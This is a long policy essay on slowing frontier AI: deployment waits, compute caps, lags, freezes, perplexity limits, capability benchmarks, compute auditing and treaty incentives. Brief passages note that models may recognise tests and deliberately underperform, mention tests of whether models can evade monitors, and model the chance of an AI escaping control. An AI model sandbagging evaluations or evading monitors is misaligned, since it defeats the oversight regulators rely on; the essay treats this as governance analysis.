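OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure of progress. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the pretraining loss, so it too can miss gains from reinforcement learning. It is also a poor way to compare models with people, because models have been better at predicting the next word of a text for years, including models that were much worse than people at most other tasks.

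Amodei proposes a similar principle, separate from the waiting period. The government would set capability thresholds and block the training or use of models that reached them without matching improvements in safety and security. In August the AI Futures Project had proposed a version that limits risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's operations would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap that chance at, for example, 1 percent a month. A company could then advance quickly if it had a strong case that doing so was safe.

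The group called a well-run version of that system ideal, but warned that companies would press the assessors to find their AIs safe and that a hostile government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wrote in December that the group disagrees with Amodei about how promising such thresholds are compared with limits on compute. Nobody can reliably measure the risk, whereas an auditor can count the chips a company is using.

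### A share of a company's compute

In November, two of the group's researchers proposed capping the share of its compute that a company may use to make AI more capable (Larsen and Dean 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute this way and 19 percent to serve customers. Under a 15 percent cap, it would have to move most of that 64 percent to serving customers, safety research or other permitted uses.

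They count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running AI systems that help with either. They admit they have no precise definition and that there are many edge cases.

The group's earlier version, from August, instead required companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities. To stop companies from passing off capabilities research as safety work, the government would make them publish the safety results and most of the code. A company that cheated would then be paying for research its competitors could use.

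A cap on the percentage of a company's computing power used for research also allows more research compute over time, because the total grows. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent reduces research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If the company doubles its total computing power every year, research compute will return to its original level after 2.1 years, or after 1.3 years if the total triples every year. A regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold the absolute amount constant.

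The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether the compute for safety research needs to come from capabilities research. The paper models a company that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers, and a regulator that tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe without making customers too much worse off. Taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models.

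When Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking compute from customers early on reduces the chance to 51 percent. When he assumes 25 percent, the chance falls to 14 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research. This suggests that some of the benefit people expect from slower progress could come from more safety research without delay. But the regulator in the model also has to keep every capability within a deadline, so the result is weak evidence about the much longer slowdowns that Lifland and his colleagues want.

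### A limit on the rate of growth

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, addresses speed more directly. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A regulator with this power could, for instance, let the length of tasks that models can complete double no more than once a year. The line would then follow a schedule, and faster progress at the frontier would not raise it.

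Such a limit requires regulators to measure capability well and choose the scale carefully. A limit of ten points a year on a test scored out of 100 becomes meaningless as scores approach 100, while a yearly doubling of task length permits a larger absolute gain each year. Developers would also have time to increase capability before the limit applied, since most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. If task length doubled every 3.6 months until then, it would double five times, a 32-fold increase.

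### How a lag, a freeze and a cap behave

The figure of 3.6 months is METR's November 2026 estimate of how quickly the length of task that models can complete half the time is doubling. At that rate, a model that is *L* months old can handle this fraction of the newest model's task length:

2^(−L/3.6)

With a two-month lag, researchers therefore have a model with about 68 percent of the frontier's task length, and with a nine-month lag, about 18 percent. If the newest model can do a job that takes a skilled person 24 hours, theirs could do jobs of about 16 hours with the two-month lag and about 4 hours with the nine-month lag. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, it could do jobs of about 22 hours.

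A lag gets stricter when progress speeds up. If task length doubled every 1.8 months, a two-month lag would hold it to 46 percent of what it would be without the lag. A nine-month lag would hold it to only 3 percent, because nine months would cover five doublings instead of two and a half. The AI Futures Project sees a political advantage in this, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect a lag to hold back little progress.

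A freeze gets stricter as time passes, even if progress does not speed up. On the day it starts, researchers can use the best available model. With task length doubling every 3.6 months, the permitted model would have 18 percent of the frontier's task length after nine months, 10 percent after a year and 1 percent after two years. The AI Futures Project thinks a single country could maintain such a freeze only if it set the level fairly high.

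These percentages ignore the effect of the rule on the frontier itself, which would advance more slowly if researchers had weaker tools. A rough model can include this. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that capability *C* grows in proportion to the capability of the model that researchers are allowed to use. With a lag of *L*:

dC/dt = k × C(t − L)

With a lag of *L*, capability settles into steady growth at a lower rate *r*, where r = k × e^(−rL) and *k* is the growth rate with no lag. Under a freeze, the research model never improves, so capability rises in a straight line instead of doubling at regular intervals. A compute cap that halves the speed of research halves *k*.

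| Rule | Doubling time if it would otherwise be 3.6 months | Doubling time if it would otherwise be 1.8 months | Growth over three years, starting from 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.8 months | 1,000-fold |
| Two-month lag | 4.8 months | 2.9 months | 180-fold |
| Nine-month lag | 7.9 months | 5.5 months | 20-fold |
| Cap that halves research speed | 7.2 months | 3.6 months | 32-fold |
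| Freeze | Keeps lengthening | Keeps lengthening | 8-fold |

The compute cap slows progress by a factor of two in both cases. The nine-month lag slows it by a factor of 2.2 in the slower case and 3.1 in the faster one. The model exaggerates how much a lag or a freeze would slow progress, because in reality human researchers still contribute and additional chips help even with older AI. But it shows why the two kinds of rule would delay progress at different stages.

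The AI Futures Project found the same pattern in more detailed modelling. Compared with minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, a lag allows faster progress while AI is weaker and slower progress once it is stronger. The group prefers to have the extra time late, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AIs can help with safety research. elifland and romeo still think compute caps are about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better. A cap has an immediate effect, while a lag or freeze does more in the long run, so they would combine them if that were politically feasible. They think the difference is small enough that people should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

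How the two compare depends partly on how much of today's progress comes from AI doing research and how much from extra compute. METR estimated that AI itself accounted for 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more computing power too. He uses an equation from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour includes work by both people and AI:

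progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If a lag reduced effective labour to a third, research would continue at about 55 percent of its former speed. Cutting research compute from 64 to 15 percent of the total would slow research to about 52 percent of its former speed if labour stayed the same. But AI researchers run on the same chips, so capping research compute would also reduce labour. If labour fell in proportion to compute, research would slow to 23 percent of its former speed. Tadepalli concludes that his estimate favours rules that restrict research compute.

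### The modelled delays

The AI Futures Project built a model of how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland used it to estimate the effects of Amodei's proposals, and Gould and Bostock separately used the latest version.

| Rule | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
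| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
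| 15 percent cap on capabilities compute | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The intelligence explosion in the last row is the period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own improvement. The year of delay from the compute cap is only loosely comparable with the 126 days from the wait, because the rows have different milestones.

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. He assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so the real delay could be shorter. The 14-day figures depend on Anthropic keeping to its wait throughout the period of rapid progress, although it has promised only an experiment. Gould and Bostock's results are close to Lifland's but do not independently confirm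 them, because both sets of results come from the same model.

The delays to superintelligence are more than twice as long as each individual wait, because a wait holds up each generation of research tools and so makes the next generation arrive later. The delays are still shorter than the sum of the waits. Gould and Bostock explain that research would continue during a wait with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude after AI starts to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, well over the 37 in the table.

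The delay to Anthropic's pretraining run has even less effect for a similar reason. The company's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the run starts late but should produce a better model. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

Larsen and Dean call their figure for the compute cap a rough estimate. It can be checked against the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which progress depends on how fast compute grows. A cap on the share reduces compute once but does not change how fast it grows afterwards, so in this model progress would eventually return to its old rate, delayed by the time it takes to regain the lost compute. For a cut from 64 to 15 percent, that delay is 1.3 years if a company's compute triples annually, which is not far from Larsen and Dean's estimate of one year. But the model leaves out research done by AI systems,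 which is Larsen and Dean's main concern.

All these rules, as Lifland points out, also depend on auditors who can see what a company's chips are doing.

### Does slowing down make AI safer?

Like MIRI, Häggström compares AI development to driving through fog near a cliff. When Amodei first called for slower progress in September, Häggström took him to mean slowing from 90 km/h to about 50. After reading the 14-day commitment, he changed that to 85, and he thinks the only safe option is to stop the car. A line that always rises will eventually permit AI that would be catastrophic.

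Supporters of pacing reply that the danger depends on how prepared people are when AI reaches a given level. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants to slow down "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as setting the speed of AI development by how much security and institutions can handle. He compares it to "flattening the curve" in an epidemic, where spreading the same number of cases over a longer period keeps hospitals from being overwhelmed. He thinks a complete pause would probably be a blunder because progress might resume later under worse conditions.

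The reply is convincing for dangers that people can prepare for, such as software flaws that developers could fix before attackers find them. It is weaker for loss of control over superintelligence, since nobody knows how long it would take to learn to prevent that. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock reply that his proposals, in their current form, would not delay development that long. A 60-day wait is about a sixth of a year.

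The AI Futures Project thinks even a year is too short. Larsen and Dean say their cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to negotiate something more durable. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years. A country that slowed down alone for that long would lose its lead. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped entirely, so a longer delay would probably require an international agreement.

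But a waiting period can get longer. If the agency in Amodei's plan extended the wait by one day every day, the newest permitted model would never change, and the lag would become a freeze. Whether the line keeps rising would then depend on whether the agency was willing to keep extending the wait, and whether the companies and their government would let it.

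## Can anyone check that an AI system is below the line?

An agency in charge of Amodei's waiting period would have to measure how capable new models were to decide which ones needed a wait. It would also have to verify that companies were really waiting, which means finding out which models they have and what they do with their chips. The naval powers had an exact definition of a ton and lacked only a way to weigh a foreign ship. With AI, even a company with full access to its own model has no agreed way to measure how capable the model is.

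### One score from many tests

Epoch AI finds that individual benchmarks, the sets of questions researchers use to compare models, tend to saturate within one to three years. By then, the best models answer nearly every question correctly, so the test can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which the AI Futures Project suggested for a capability limit, avoids this problem by combining benchmarks.

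According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, it combines nearly 40 of them. A model counts as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Statistical models of this type usually look like this:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the results at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared on one scale, as long as other models' results connect the tests.

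Epoch AI's index is not precise enough for a legal limit. It scores OpenAI's o3 at 147, with an uncertainty range of 145.3 to 148.5. The best score rises by about 16.6 points a year (Epoch AI, quoted by Ivanov in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*), so the range covers more than two months of progress. Anthropic's in-house version of the index scores o3 at 149. If the ceiling were 148, o3 would be legal under Epoch AI's version but illegal under Anthropic's.

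Epoch AI requires at least four results before it scores a model, and runs some of the tests itself so that developers cannot report only their best results. It acknowledges that developers can still make a model look better than it is by training for particular benchmarks. Under a capability ceiling, developers would want a model to look worse than it is, and Epoch AI's safeguards don't address that. Outsiders also cannot test a model that its developer keeps private.

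### Hours of human work

To measure capability, METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's "time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. This measure stood at about an hour in March 2025. METR's November 2026 update put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

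Legislators would probably find hours easier to understand than index points. But to measure a long horizon, testers need tasks at least that long and people willing to do them. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 270 hours after another year, and each attempt by a person would take nearly seven working weeks.

METR's tasks also differ in more than length. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a critique from before the release of GPT-5, points out that the short tasks tended to be easy, such as a web search, while the long ones needed specialised knowledge of machine learning. Part of a rise in the horizon could therefore come from better knowledge or coding rather than a greater ability to keep going for longer.

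The index and METR's time horizon broadly agree. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated by 90 percent on the index in April 2024 and by 40 percent on the time horizon that October. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both measures depend on the kinds of task that developers were training their models to do at the time.

### Perplexity

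A tester can measure a model's perplexity without exam questions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If that was 25 percent, the loss for that word is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. The average over a long text is the pretraining loss, and *e* to the power of that average is the perplexity.

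The next table lists some of the losses OpenAI published in November 2026 alongside scores from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). A perplexity of 2.47 means that, on average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing between about two and a half equally likely options.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Perplexity | Capability score |
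|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 2.47 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one.

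Pachocki did not propose perplexity as the only yardstick. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a set standard. He attached four caveats, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- labs' figures are hard to compare
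- a loss figure is not connected to any test that tells a regulator what to do
- perplexity misses progress outside pretraining
- nobody knows how low it can go

Comparing models by their loss is hard partly because they divide text into different units, called tokens. Suppose one model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a probability of 25 percent, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits it into "choco" and "late", and gives the first half 25 percent and the second half 100 percent. It is no better at predicting the word, but its average loss per token is 0.69. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens.

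The choice of text also matters. Patel and Han decided against ranking their models by loss on a fixed text because each had learned from different data, and a model best predicts text that resembles its training data. OpenAI used its own code, which is a poor choice for judging anyone else's model. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test fairly easily, and Ivanov has already done something similar for 19 open-weight models. He used web text, code and a mixture of other writing, all from after the models' training data ended, and his main result hardly depended on which he chose.

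That result also shows that a perplexity limit would miss much of the progress in capabilities. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on the capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov infers that a cap on perplexity could at most slow progress to half its present speed, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. He is unsure that this holds for closed models. The estimate could also be too optimistic, because companies would put all their effort into methods the cap did not restrict.

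The hardest caveat to deal with may be that loss is not connected to practical tests. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator could set a limit at a loss of 0.8 without knowing what a model at that loss can do. The steps would also have to be small. At the speeds that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR found, OpenAI would, before February 2026, have needed more than a year to reduce loss by as much as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and it now needs about two months.

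A company could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues observe that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but may still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but to find subtler versions they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Honest changes, such as training models to predict several tokens at once, could also cause disputes. Kaplan thinks a developer could worsen its loss figure with almost no drawback, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also fears that a limit would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where flawed training tasks have already contributed to some recent incidents.

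Perplexity is therefore useful for following the progress of companies that report it honestly, but it is a weak basis for a limit that someone wants to evade. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on it as a first standard to improve on. Kaplan would share loss figures but track three other things: a general capability score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

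### Why a low score proves little

Solving a problem shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails doesn't necessarily lack it. The testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or a poor prompt, and its score may rise later as users find better ways to run it.

According to Techkoll, METR suggested on 5 December 2026 that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. METR offered this as a possible reason why OpenAI's perplexity figures show a sudden acceleration and the capability indexes do not. If this is right, two models that score the same when limited to short answers could score very differently when allowed longer ones.

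Saturated tests hide differences in a similar way. In the formula above, a model with a(C − D) = 4 scores 98.2 percent, and one at 5 scores 99.3 percent. The same step from 0 to 1, in the middle of the scale, raises the score from 50 to 73 percent. A regulator who used an old benchmark near the top of its range would see scores barely change while models improved a great deal.

Models can sometimes recognise a test. A capable model that does so could deliberately underperform, and testers would then record a low score.

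Tests can show that a model is over a limit, but they can't fully establish that it is under one. This is a fairly manageable problem for a trigger, because a regulator can apply the extra duties to every model in doubt without adding much burden. Under a cap, the drafters would have to leave a margin for undiscovered ability, and so would ban some models that are below the line.

### What outsiders can see

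A limit on compute avoids most of these problems because operations are much easier to define than ability, but somebody still has to count them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the European, American and British rules have all relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

Outsiders' estimates of training compute can be badly wrong. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses. Outside observers had assumed far more.

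Ansari sorts 20 proposed methods by how close they are to use. The table shows the main ones.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Chip-hours used by each customer | In use, but blind to privately owned clusters |
| Electricity meters and infrared images | That a large cluster exists, and roughly how busy it is | Available now |
| Visits to data centres | Which chips are there | Available now, but labour-intensive |
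| Software that recognises training from power and network use | Whether a job is AI training | Works with cooperative operators; nobody has tested it properly against evasion |
| Timing signals between a chip and known servers | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term |
| A registry of chips from factory to disposal | Who should have which chips | Near-term |
| Secure areas inside a chip that certify what it ran | Facts about a job, without its contents | Needs development for large clusters |
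| Tamper-resistant counters on the chip | Total operations | Needs development |
| Training records that inspectors can replay | That a declared run produced a given model | Needs development |

Electricity use can help find a giant data centre but is a poor way to find a small one. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out in a city. A power meter also cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

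Software that recognises AI training has reached 95 percent accuracy, but most of its alarms can still be false when training jobs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 jobs on a cloud service are AI training and that the software is right 95 percent of the time for both kinds. It will find 95 of the training jobs but also flag 495 of the 9,900 others, so about five out of six alarms will be false. The software can narrow a search, but a person still has to check the jobs it flags.

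The methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least mature. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers built the counters for debugging, and the chip's owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure versions, which would take another 4 years to spread widely enough, for a total of at least five and a half years. He thinks designers should aim for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic.

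### Auditing a company's own accounts

Regulators who cannot wait for new chips could require companies to record how they use their computing power and hire auditors to check the records. Larsen and Dean set out this approach, called verified compute allocation disclosures, in three steps.

First, the company logs every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours and details such as the user, chip type, model, data, and whether the output will be used for training.

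The company then converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100 equivalents, and sorts the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. AI would do much of the sorting, and people would do some. The company also estimates how much of its equipment stood idle, including spares, broken machines and new racks not yet in service.

Finally, it publishes the share that went to each use and the share of equipment that stood idle, which is 7 percent in the plan's example. Larsen and Dean wrote the plan quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

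In Lifland's account, auditors must confirm that the chips they can see did what the company claims, and that no other chips are doing forbidden work out of sight. Inspections, purchase records and electricity bills help with the second task. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours to account for in a 30-day month. If its logs add up to 68 million, the auditors need to know what happened in the other 4 million.

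How much such a gap matters depends on the limit. An H100 that performs 10^15 useful operations a second needs about 278,000 chip-hours for a run of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the MIRI drafts. That is 0.4 percent of the company's chip-hours for the month, so the missing 4 million hours would be enough for 14 forbidden runs. Under a 15 percent cap on capabilities research, the same gap equals 5.6 percentage points. If all of it were secret research, the company would be doing 37 percent more than the rule allows, which is serious but would not defeat the purpose of the cap.

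The 7 percent that stands idle in the example is larger than this gap, so the auditors would have to check idle chips as carefully as busy ones. An audit also cannot settle what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean argue that the exact definition matters little, as long as a company cannot use the permitted categories to make its AI much more capable. That is reasonable for a slowdown, where a few misclassified jobs do limited harm, but it gives an auditor little to cite in a dispute.

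### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a technical expert.

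Suppose, for illustration, that there were 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors picked sites at random. They would have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test with three visits, and a 55 percent chance with seven. Neither number of visits would have satisfied a government that wanted certainty. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

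Khrushchev's reluctance was partly rational, because an inspector who can look for a bomb test can also look at everything else nearby. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, each state needs enough access to judge whether the other is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a later crisis or war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would rather limit their weapons. Satellites eased the problem for missile silos in the SALT talks, because they let each side count the other's launchers without seeing much of what was inside.

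Evidence that an AI company is complying can reveal its secrets. A log of how the company divided its computing also shows which ideas it is pursuing, on what data and with how many chips. OpenAI's perplexity figures took up only one graph, but Pachocki still acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Publishing so little can also leave the result open to manipulation. To rule that out, auditors would have to read the training code, which is far more valuable to a rival.

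METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how confidentiality can limit verification even when the company and the auditor are both American. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to remove confidential information before publication. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and say which ones depended on evidence that readers could not see. That may be enough for people who trust METR, but the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept it, and the American government would be unlikely to accept an equivalent arrangement from a Chinese laboratory.

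Daley applies the argument to a US-China agreement that uses a compute threshold as a trigger rather than a cap. Each country would declare any training run above the threshold in advance and let the other monitor it, but could then go ahead. A joint body would compare lists of chips with records that are hard to alter secretly, and ask for a visit if they did not match. This would give both sides warning of a sudden advance. Daley thinks the agreement is plausible only if neither country expects a temporary lead to become permanent, because a country that expected this would give away its advantage by warning its rival.

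He also argues that the problems make each other worse. Giving inspectors more access provides more assurance but exposes more secrets, and protecting those secrets leaves more doubt. Better AI tools would help inspectors find violations in a set of records, but also work out things the host never meant to reveal. Domestic opponents of the agreement could then point to any remaining doubt and demand still more access.

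New hardware might ease this problem. A secure area in a chip could certify that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the code or data. Ansari reports that Nvidia's current version does not work across many chips at once, but a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Purely mathematical proofs that reveal only compliance with the limit would take too much computing at that scale. Another proposal is a neutral cluster that both sides trust, where inspectors could replay parts of a training run. Until something like this works, governments can verify limits on domestic companies much more thoroughly than limits on each other.

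### What each kind of limit needs checked

| Limit | What auditors must establish | What they need to see | The hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | No training run went over the number | All chips, and which jobs belong to the same run | Finding a small run among a great deal of permitted work |
| Capability freeze | No model is better than the reference | The models themselves, and a saved copy of the reference | Proving that a model cannot do something |
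| Deployment lag | No model that is still waiting did AI research | Which model ran on each chip, and for whom | Tracing research done elsewhere |
| Compute-share cap | Capabilities research stayed within its percentage | Total chip-hours and the purpose of each job | Deciding what counts |

Lifland points out that auditors would have to check a lot even for a deployment lag, which looks like the simplest of these because a hash filed with an auditor fixes each model's identity and date. A company could serve a new model to customers before its own researchers were allowed to use it, so auditors would have to make sure that nobody used the customer version for research and brought the results back inside. They would also have to make sure that the company was not using a competitor's latest model for research, and account for all the chips, as with a cap on compute.

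The freeze has a different weakness, which is that inspectors cannot be sure they have seen every model a company has. A trained model is a file, and one with a trillion parameters can fit on a single disk. In practice inspectors would probably also watch the chips, which they can count, since a hidden model is of little use until somebody runs it.

### Does it matter whether the line moves?

What a limit measures generally matters more to an auditor than whether it moves. An agency can detect a run of 10^25 operations with the same chip counts and logs it uses to detect one of 10^24, so it could raise a compute cap without changing its inspections. Lowering the cap would make inspection harder, because a forbidden run of 10^23 operations would use only 0.04 percent of the month's chip-hours in the earlier example. A lag moves constantly but needs only a dated register of models as its reference.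 A capability freeze requires the most difficult tests even though it never moves, and the reference model's score will rise as testers learn to get better performance from it.

Moving the line causes trouble when the steps are smaller than the measurement error. A line that rose with the frontier on Epoch AI's index would go up by about 1.4 points a month, while the uncertainty for o3 is about 1.6 points in either direction. If regulators moved the line every month, they could not say with confidence whether a model near it was legal. Moving it once a year would work better, though each jump would be much bigger.

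Checking a line that depends on somebody else's technology also requires checking that technology. Outsiders' guesses about the size of training runs can be far off, as Anthropic's disclosure shows, but anyone can download the best open-weight model and test it.

Moving lines are harder to agree on than fixed ones. Parties that choose a fixed number argue only once about whether to allow three inspections or seven, while those that plan to revise it must repeat the argument at every review. A formula can spare them this, but only if they trust the figures that go into it. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States had to choose a new battleship limit without knowing the size of Japan's *Yamato*. Regulators who tied a limit to a rival country's best unreleased model would face the same problem unless the rival let them test it.

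## Who would gain by evading, leaving or refusing an AI limit?

Auditors can miss a forbidden training run or a hidden model, so a government that accepts a limit has to consider what its rivals could gain by cheating. The gain depends on how much a secret lead is worth, how likely other governments are to notice, and how long they would need to respond.

### When cheating pays

Suppose two countries have agreed on a limit, and one of them could secretly build a forbidden model in 18 months. Each month, the other country has a 10 percent chance of discovering the project. After discovering it, that country would need six months to stop the project or catch up with it. The project therefore succeeds if it stays hidden for the first 12 months, and the probability of that is 0.9^12, or about 28 percent.

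Success gives the cheater a lead worth *V*. Failure costs it 10, through sanctions and the loss of the agreement. If *P* is the probability of success, cheating pays on average when:

P × V > (1 − P) × 10

The table uses two values of *V*. A lead worth 10 might be a few months' advantage in business and intelligence work. A lead worth 1,000 stands for a lasting monopoly, in which the first country to build the model can stop anyone else from building one.

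| Monthly chance of detection | Months needed to respond | Chance of success | Average payoff if the lead is worth 10 | Average payoff if the lead is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28% | −4.4 | +275 |
| 10% | 15 | 73% | +4.6 | +726 |
| 3% | 6 | 69% | +3.9 | +691 |
| 30% | 6 | 1.4% | −9.7 | +4 |

If the lead is temporary, good monitoring and a fast response are enough to make cheating a loss on average. If it is permanent, a country gains on average by cheating even when the project fails almost 99 times in 100. With a 10 percent monthly chance of detection and a six-month response, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to almost 400 to deter cheating. Each country can also work out the other's incentive to cheat, so both have a reason to cheat first for fear of coming second.

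These numbers are invented, but people do disagree this much about *V*. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief among American policymakers that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence wins. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth running.

Even someone who believes in a decisive advantage has reasons to value it at less than 1,000. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that if spies can steal a model's weights, a rival may keep pace and the leader never gains a monopoly. A rival that sees the monopoly coming may also attack. In one war game about a race to superintelligence, the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that a country can also come out ahead of its rival and still be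 worse off than if neither had raced.

The winner might also lose control of what it built. Suppose the model is worth 1,000 to a country that controls it and −2,000 if it escapes. Once the chance of escape is above one in three, the country should expect a net loss from building the model, even if nobody could detect it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But the decision depends on the risk that leaders believe in. A president who put the chance of escape at 5 percent would still value the model at 850.

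A company that breaks a domestic limit makes a similar calculation, but its own government can fine it, jail its managers and put auditors in its offices. AI companies often cite China as the reason they can't slow down, but Thorbecke (2026) thinks in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the strongest pressure on them comes from each other. If so, a domestic rule that bound all of them could relieve much of that pressure without a treaty.

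### What the reference point does for leaders and followers

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. How a limit would affect that lead depends on the reference point used to set the limit.

| Rule | Effect on the leader | Effect on a follower seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at today's frontier | Stops at once | Can catch up to the line |
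| Each country stays at its own level | Stops at once | Stops too, and remains behind |
| Fixed ratio between the two | Keeps its rank | Can grow only if the leader does |
| Same growth rate for both | Keeps its rank | Keeps its rank, while the absolute gap widens |
| Nine-month wait, counted from when each country trained its own model | Research tools are nine months old | Research tools are nine months old |
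| Research only with models no better than the world's best of nine months ago | Gives up nine months of progress in its tools | Gives up about two months |

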